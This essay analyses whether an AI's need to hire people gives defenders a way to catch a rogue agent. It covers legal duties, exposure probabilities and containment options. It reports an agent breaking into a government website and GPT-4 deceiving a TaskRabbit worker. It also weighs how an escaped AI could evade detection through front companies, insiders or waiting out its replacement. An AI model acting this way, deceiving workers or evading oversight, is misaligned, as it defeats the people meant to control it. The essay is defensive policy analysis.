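An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be a party to a contract. JURIST points out that a contract an AI agent makes must belong to somebody, whether the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract that no person reviewed, and the contract can bind the person or firm that used the software. A company whose agent orders 40 servers through its established account will probably have to pay, even if nobody approved the purchase. If an AI had broken into the account, the company would have a much better defence, and the worker or supplier might go unpaid.

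Responsibility for harm is less settled. A JURIST article raises the concern that a generative agent may give an unlawful instruction its user neither wrote nor could have predicted, and civil liability often depends on what a defendant should have foreseen. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility simply by saying the AI acted on its own. A British Columbia tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares.

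Smykowski's view will probably become easier to defend as incidents accumulate. Live Science reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website after meeting obstacles. A company that deploys a similar agent now can hardly argue that the risk of it exceeding its instructions was unforeseeable. But a victim would still have to connect a particular company's carelessness to the harm.

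New European Union product liability rules treat software as a product and allow claims for injury and damaged property without proof of negligence. They cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They would help someone hurt by a defective AI system more than an electrician with an unpaid invoice, who would still rely mainly on contract law.

### When an unwitting worker is liable

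Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a worker who reasonably believes a job is harmless usually commits no crime by doing it. JURIST gives the example of an agent that hires three people to track someone's movements. One reports when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third notes which car is parked outside a house at night. All three may be unaware they are helping to follow someone.

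American courts can treat a worker as knowing a fact if the worker believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule is unlikely to apply to a courier who takes a sealed box at a normal price, but it might apply to one who receives $5,000 to carry the box across town and promises not to ask questions.

A worker can also be guilty of a smaller offence without knowing the larger purpose. Someone who lies to a bank to open an account for the AI may commit fraud, even if they believe the customer is an ordinary business. An electrician who leaves a dangerous connection is responsible for the bad work, and some licensing offences require no knowledge of the customer. In the server room example, movers and technicians who did lawful work properly would probably not be criminally liable, but the person who knowingly signed the lease under a false name would face much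 greater legal risk.

### The European duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI. Amendments published in July 2026 (listed on EUR-Lex as Regulation 2026/1744) delayed other parts of the Act but not this one. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general application date of 2 August 2026.

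The date is easy to confuse because a related duty has a later one. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI had no such extension. Developers who break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

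The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the transparency duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and name the person it is acting for. If the developer can't predict whether the agent will meet people, the agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to meet someone.

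Naming the person behind the agent would help a worker far more than a label saying "AI", but the legal basis for requiring it is weaker. The guidelines are not binding, and Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent". The Commission considered adding such concepts in the 2026 amendments but decided against it. In its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects the guidelines to shape how national authorities enforce the Act, but a court could still interpret the duty more narrowly.

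The disclosure also has to be clear. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, says in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* that a notice in the terms of use is not enough and that "I am a digital assistant" is too vague. If someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI, the system must tell them. GPT-4's claim to the TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment would break this rule.

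The disclosure duty may not cover a gig posting that an agent publishes and never discusses, because the guidelines limit the duty to two-way exchanges. Once the agent replies to an applicant, the duty probably applies. It does not apply if a person properly reviews the agent's messages and sends them as their own. A platform that only carries the messages has no disclosure duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any labels.

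The rules are weakest for an AI acting without permission. Under the guidelines, unauthorised use of a system in Europe should not by itself make the rules apply to a foreign developer that never offered the system there. If an American company's internal model escaped and hired an electrician in Lisbon, the company might therefore have no disclosure duty under Article 50, even though the electrician would have good reason to want the disclosure.

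### Platform work in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, protects people who find work through apps. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that all but four missed the deadline, and 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. In the other countries, a worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform until a national law takes effect.

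The directive presumes that workers are employees when the platform directs and controls their work. It also bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to explain their automated systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission estimates that about one in five of the EU's platform workers, or nearly nine million of some 43 million, have the wrong legal status.

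To count as a digital labour platform, a service must meet all four conditions in the European Union's definition:

- It operates at least partly online.
- A customer requests the service.
- Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it.
- It uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions.

A site that assigns workers by algorithm would probably qualify as a platform, but a noticeboard that only lists workers' phone numbers probably would not. An agent that finds an electrician in a directory and calls him does not create a platform.

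The directive's duties concern how a platform treats its workers, so a platform could comply fully and still accept an order that no human approved. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describes what may be the most useful provision for investigators, which requires platforms to declare work in the country where people do it. That should make it easier to find the workers, but not the customer.

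AI customers could also complicate employment status. JURIST argues that the more exactly a machine specifies a task, the stronger the case for calling the worker an employee. But the AI can't be the employer, so a court would have to choose between the platform and whoever owns the agent's account.

### State disclosure rules and the gap they leave

Some American states have disclosure rules, but most are meant to protect customers rather than workers. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bars using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale. Hiring a mover is a purchase of services, so the law could cover an agent that pretends to be human to hire one. But the law requires an intent to deceive, which may be hard to prove against an owner who didn't know about the agent's message.

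Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and has stricter rules for some licensed professions. Maine's 2025 law requires disclosure when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Neither law fits gig workers well, because they sell a service rather than buy one.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Does it reach an AI's gig posting? |
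|---|---|---|
| Bank identity checks | Banks and payment firms | They identify the account owner, not who placed the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The AI's developer | Probably once the agent exchanges messages with a worker |
| EU Platform Work Directive | The platform | It can protect the worker but doesn't check the customer |
| California's bot law | The person using the bot | Possibly, if the agent hides what it is to get a deal |
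| Utah's and Maine's laws | Businesses dealing with consumers | Probably not |
| Contract law | Usually the account owner | Yes, but only after the agent has placed the order |

None of these rules requires anyone to confirm, before work starts, that a responsible person approved the order. Part of this gap would close if platforms had to identify customers as carefully as tax rules require them to identify workers. Lawmakers could then require the named customer to confirm unusual physical jobs through a channel the agent doesn't control.

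Such a rule would also exclude some honest people. The Iranian lawyer in JURIST complains that automated compliance systems often block far more than the law requires because they treat nationality itself as a risk. A customer without a bank account or accepted identity papers might have similar trouble hiring someone to move a sofa. Limiting the check to expensive or unusual jobs would exempt most of these customers, though it would miss an AI that kept each job cheap and ordinary.

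## How far the need for paid people gives defenders a chokepoint

Even perfect customer checks at every platform, supplier and bank would do little to stop a misaligned AI that could get its physical work done another way. How much such checks are worth depends on whether hiring is a chokepoint. There are four tests:

- Coverage: most routes to the harm pass through hiring.
- Visibility: defenders can see the hiring.
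- Timing: defenders can act before the harm happens.
- Cost of substitutes: the AI's alternatives to hiring are slow, risky or unreliable.

Failing badly on any one test can cancel out good results on the others. For example, a bank may hold a complete record of what an AI paid its electrician, but the record prevents nothing if investigators don't read it until a year later.

### Three cases tested

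Hiring looks most like a chokepoint in the server-room plan. An agent can't get racks into a rented unit without people, so every version of that plan requires hiring, though the agent could still stay online by renting cloud capacity. The plan is hard to spot at present because each order looks ordinary and nobody compares orders across platforms and suppliers. But defenders would have time to look, since the 132 hours of one-off work would probably take weeks to arrange. The room also needs repairs for as long as it runs, so defenders who miss the installation get more chances.

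A plan that needs only two or three errands, like the one in Yudkowsky's story, is much harder to stop this way. Defenders would see a few ordinary orders, if they saw anything, and the harm could follow within days of the last one. A single persuaded helper could also replace all the hired workers. Against such a plan, defenders would do better to screen orders for dangerous goods, as DNA suppliers do, than to watch couriers.

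Hiring hardly matters in a world where AI already manages firms and their staff. There might also be little warning in such a world, according to Christiano, who compared it to the period before a coup. Each AI system behaves well because it expects the others to stop it if it doesn't. If a war or some other shock made a coup look likely to succeed, many might stop behaving well at once.

| Test | Server room | A few errands | AI already manages firms |
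|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for hardware of the AI's own, poor for staying online | Good, unless one ally does everything | Poor |
| Visibility | Poor now, but could improve | Poor | Poor, since AI does most of the monitoring |
| Timing | Good | Poor | Poor if many systems act together |
| Cost of substitutes | Moderate | Low | The AI needs none |

### How the risk of exposure accumulates

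An order is exposed when someone who can act learns that no responsible person approved it. If each order independently has a chance p of being exposed, the chance that n orders all escape exposure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each order carries a 1 percent chance of exposure, the total chance is about 5 percent after 5 orders and about 95 percent after 300. It reaches 50 percent at the 69th order.

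| Chance of exposure per order | 5 orders | 30 orders | 300 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | Over 99.9% |

The server room requires about 30 orders in its first year: five one-off jobs, the purchase of the servers and 24 repair visits. Three hundred orders would equip and maintain ten such rooms for a year.

If each order carries a 1 percent chance of exposure, one room has a 26 percent chance of being exposed in its first year. Six of the year's 30 orders come before the room is working, and their combined risk is just under 6 percent. The rest of the risk comes from repairs. The accumulated risk of exposure is therefore a much bigger problem for an AI that has to keep hardware running than for one that needs it for a week.

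### Why orders aren't independent

Linked orders can expose each other. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1 percent for the first order to an address but rises by one percentage point with each later order, because the landlord or supplier has more to compare. Five orders then give a 14 percent chance of exposure, instead of the 5 percent they would give if the chance stayed at 1 percent per order. One exposure can also uncover the rest, as when investigators followed Didenko's payments to several laptop hosts. The AI would then lose the whole project instead of one delivery.

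Many orders can also go undetected for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that existing checks expose 5 percent of a particular AI's orders, and a four-in-five chance that they expose none. The average is still 1 percent per order, but the chance that at least one of 300 orders is exposed is now only 20 percent, not 95 percent. This is a serious possibility because the same AI writes all the orders.

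The formula can also overestimate the chance of detection when reports are scattered. Suppose each of the server room's 30 orders has a 10 percent chance of producing a vague complaint, and investigators act only when they have two complaints about the same customer. If one office receives all the complaints, the chance that it gets at least two is 82 percent. If six offices each cover five orders and don't share complaints, the chance that any of them gets at least two is 40 percent. If 30 firms each handle one order and keep complaints to themselves, the chance is zero.

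Pooling complaints could therefore double the chance of a response even if workers noticed no more than they do now. However, many complaints would be about innocent customers.

### Substitutes for paid labor

If hiring became difficult, an AI might turn to lawful front companies, persuaded insiders or existing automation, or it might wait for robots.

A front company makes orders to hired workers look more ordinary, though the AI still needs the workers. If it cut the chance of exposure from 1 percent per order to 0.1 percent, the risk over the server room's first year would fall from 26 percent to 3 percent. But the AI would need someone to register the company and open its bank account. That person learns far more than a mover does, and could go to the police or disappear with the money. The company also puts every order under one name, so a single exposure is more likely to uncover everything.

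A persuaded insider, such as a technician with a key to a data center, could do work that would otherwise take several strangers. But the AI has to approach the insider first, and an employee usually knows whom to report it to. In the Amsterdam experiment described earlier, about 9 percent of students reported the experimenter. If employees reported an AI's approach at the same rate, one approach would be about as risky as nine paid orders that each carried a 1 percent risk. Students are a rough guide to technicians, because employers may have trained technicians to report such approaches.

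Pushing an AI towards insiders could itself be a success for defenders. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a RAND security framework that would force superintelligent systems onto routes with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading humans. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that such a system would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A hiring check is weaker than a safeguard built on those limits, because a program that physically can't lift a server could still pay a person $50 to do it.

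To use existing automation, the AI may have to break into a machine's controls. That leaves traces that a company's security staff already look for, so the AI exchanges one risk of detection for another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* raises the possibility that an AI might also avoid physical work altogether by storing itself in pieces on many consumer devices. It wouldn't need a room or technicians, but the paper acknowledges that such a system might be extremely slow.

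The risk an AI takes by waiting for robots depends on whether people can still control it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI has no need to hurry, because people who have lost control will probably never regain it. Before they lose control, though, a developer can retrain or replace the model. If the chance of that were 50 percent a year, an AI that waited five years would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting that long. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take significant risks, and hiring strangers could be one of them. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals could wait longer.

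The wait might also end with tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, rather than with robots. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems might develop such machines by directing people and robots in laboratory research. This could make the wait much shorter, but the AI would still need laboratory workers at the start, unless robots could do all the work.

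### Hiring checks compared with securing models and hardware

Plans for loss-of-control emergencies focus mostly on computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five kinds of infrastructure that advanced AI systems need to survive and operate: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. Human labor isn't on the list, although people currently maintain all five. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights and tracking computing resources.

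Those are the right first priorities. Securing the weights can stop an AI before it leaves its developer's servers, and a developer has far fewer servers to guard than a large platform has orders to check. Every copy of an AI also has to run on a computer, while only some plans involve hiring people.

If developers' security stops 90 percent of attempted escapes and hiring checks stop 26 percent of the rest, the share of attempts that succeed falls from 10 percent to 7.4 percent. Developers could achieve the same result without hiring checks by stopping 92.6 percent of attempts themselves. The better investment depends on what each costs, but these figures are no reason to spend heavily on hiring checks while security can still be improved cheaply.

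Hiring checks are more valuable once someone has stolen an AI's weights or a developer has published them, since security can no longer help. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* distinguishes containing an AI at its source from stopping it when it tries to do harm. If defenders could reliably stop the harm, they would also be protected against a criminal or a rogue state whose AI obeyed perfectly. Monitoring work orders offers a little of this protection, since a platform can stop a suspicious job without knowing whether a person or an AI chose the goal.

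Hiring checks might catch things that hardware tracking can miss. A scheme that tracked only advanced AI chips would overlook the 40 ordinary servers in the earlier example, but somebody would still have to carry them into the room and connect the power.

### Who would receive a report

Suppose the electrician decides that something is wrong. He could tell several people, each of whom could stop part of the project.

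| Who hears about it | What they could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform | The account and any jobs or payments still pending on the site | Orders placed elsewhere |
| Equipment supplier | A shipment that hasn't left | Servers already in the room |
| Landlord or electricity company | Access or power, if the contract and the law allow it | Copies of the AI in other buildings |
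| Police | The whole room, usually with a warrant | Machines in other countries |
| AI developer or cloud provider | Copies on computers it controls | Copies on anyone else's computers |

The police have the widest powers here but would have little reason to use them. An absent customer with a room full of servers isn't evidence of a crime, and an officer who did become suspicious would probably think of fraud before thinking of AI.

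It is also unclear who should take charge if someone suspects an AI. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and protect whistleblowers who work for AI developers. An electrician who doesn't work for a developer would need a separate channel. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, which is a good reason to investigate a few racks before there is proof of something larger.

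Governments have shown interest in warning systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Such a system could take reports from platforms and suppliers as well as AI companies.

RAND has also rehearsed a much larger emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

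The advisers' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and they saw little prospect of responding in both ways. Work orders could help investigators identify who was responsible, because they can be traced to bank accounts, addresses and machines. They could also mislead investigators, since a hidden customer who pays strangers to look after computers resembles a North Korean laptop operation.

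Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Disconnecting a suspicious server room is a smaller version of this. Participants thought the US government was poorly equipped to shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure, and would depend on the companies that made and ran them. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines.

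Defenders have much worse options once an AI has spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He thought none was likely to be reliable. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land with strong enough pulses would take about 150 detonations, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack.

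Vermeer assumed that the AI could already survive without human maintainers, and he left out local measures such as cutting a data center's power. An AI that still needs a technician twice a month is much more vulnerable to those measures. The need for labor matters partly because, while it lasts, defenders can still respond by getting a warrant and cutting the power.

Shutting down one room might not end the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means eliminating the AI before anyone lifts the restrictions. If copies survive elsewhere, lifting the restrictions leaves defenders facing the same threat again. Investigators should therefore keep the room's disks and trace its payments before anyone reconnects the equipment. They may also have to choose between raiding the room immediately and watching it for a few days to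 find other rooms, though waiting gives the AI more time to act.

### The best case for the chokepoint

Hiring gets harder to hide as an AI's plans grow. Ten server rooms need ten times as many orders as one, and a robot factory needs a large workforce on a single site. Defenders need to expose the AI only once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, so small risks of being caught would have time to add up. Even checks that rarely catch anyone might deter an AI that couldn't tell which orders were safe.

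This argument holds only if each order carries a more than negligible chance of exposure, and nobody has measured that chance. If it were 0.01 percent, 300 orders would give only a 3 percent chance of exposure. Gradual loss of control could also favor the AI, because firms might use those years to hand it the management of workers they already employ. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has to build something large in secret before people trust it with much.

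### The best case against it

A skeptic could reply that hiring checks guard a route a dangerous AI is unlikely to use. An AI capable of taking over would probably wait for robots or work through firms that already obeyed it. Meanwhile, the checks would delay honest customers, create sensitive records and encourage people to think they had dealt with the problem. Making the checks compulsory could also be difficult. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) found limited optimism among 24 American experts surveyed in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

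The skeptic is probably right about the most capable systems, so hiring checks shouldn't be the main defense. But the easiest checks are mostly justified without takeover scenarios. For example, the supplier's phone call about a new address already makes sense as protection against fraud. The first agents to hire people without permission may also be much clumsier than the AI the skeptic has in mind, and catching one would provide evidence about what later systems might do.

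Developers could easily waste that evidence. Christiano warned that training a model not to repeat bad behavior it was caught doing may teach it to behave well, or may teach it which bad behavior people are likely to detect. He didn't know which was more likely. A developer that catches its model hiring an electrician without permission should therefore find out why the model did so before training it to stop.
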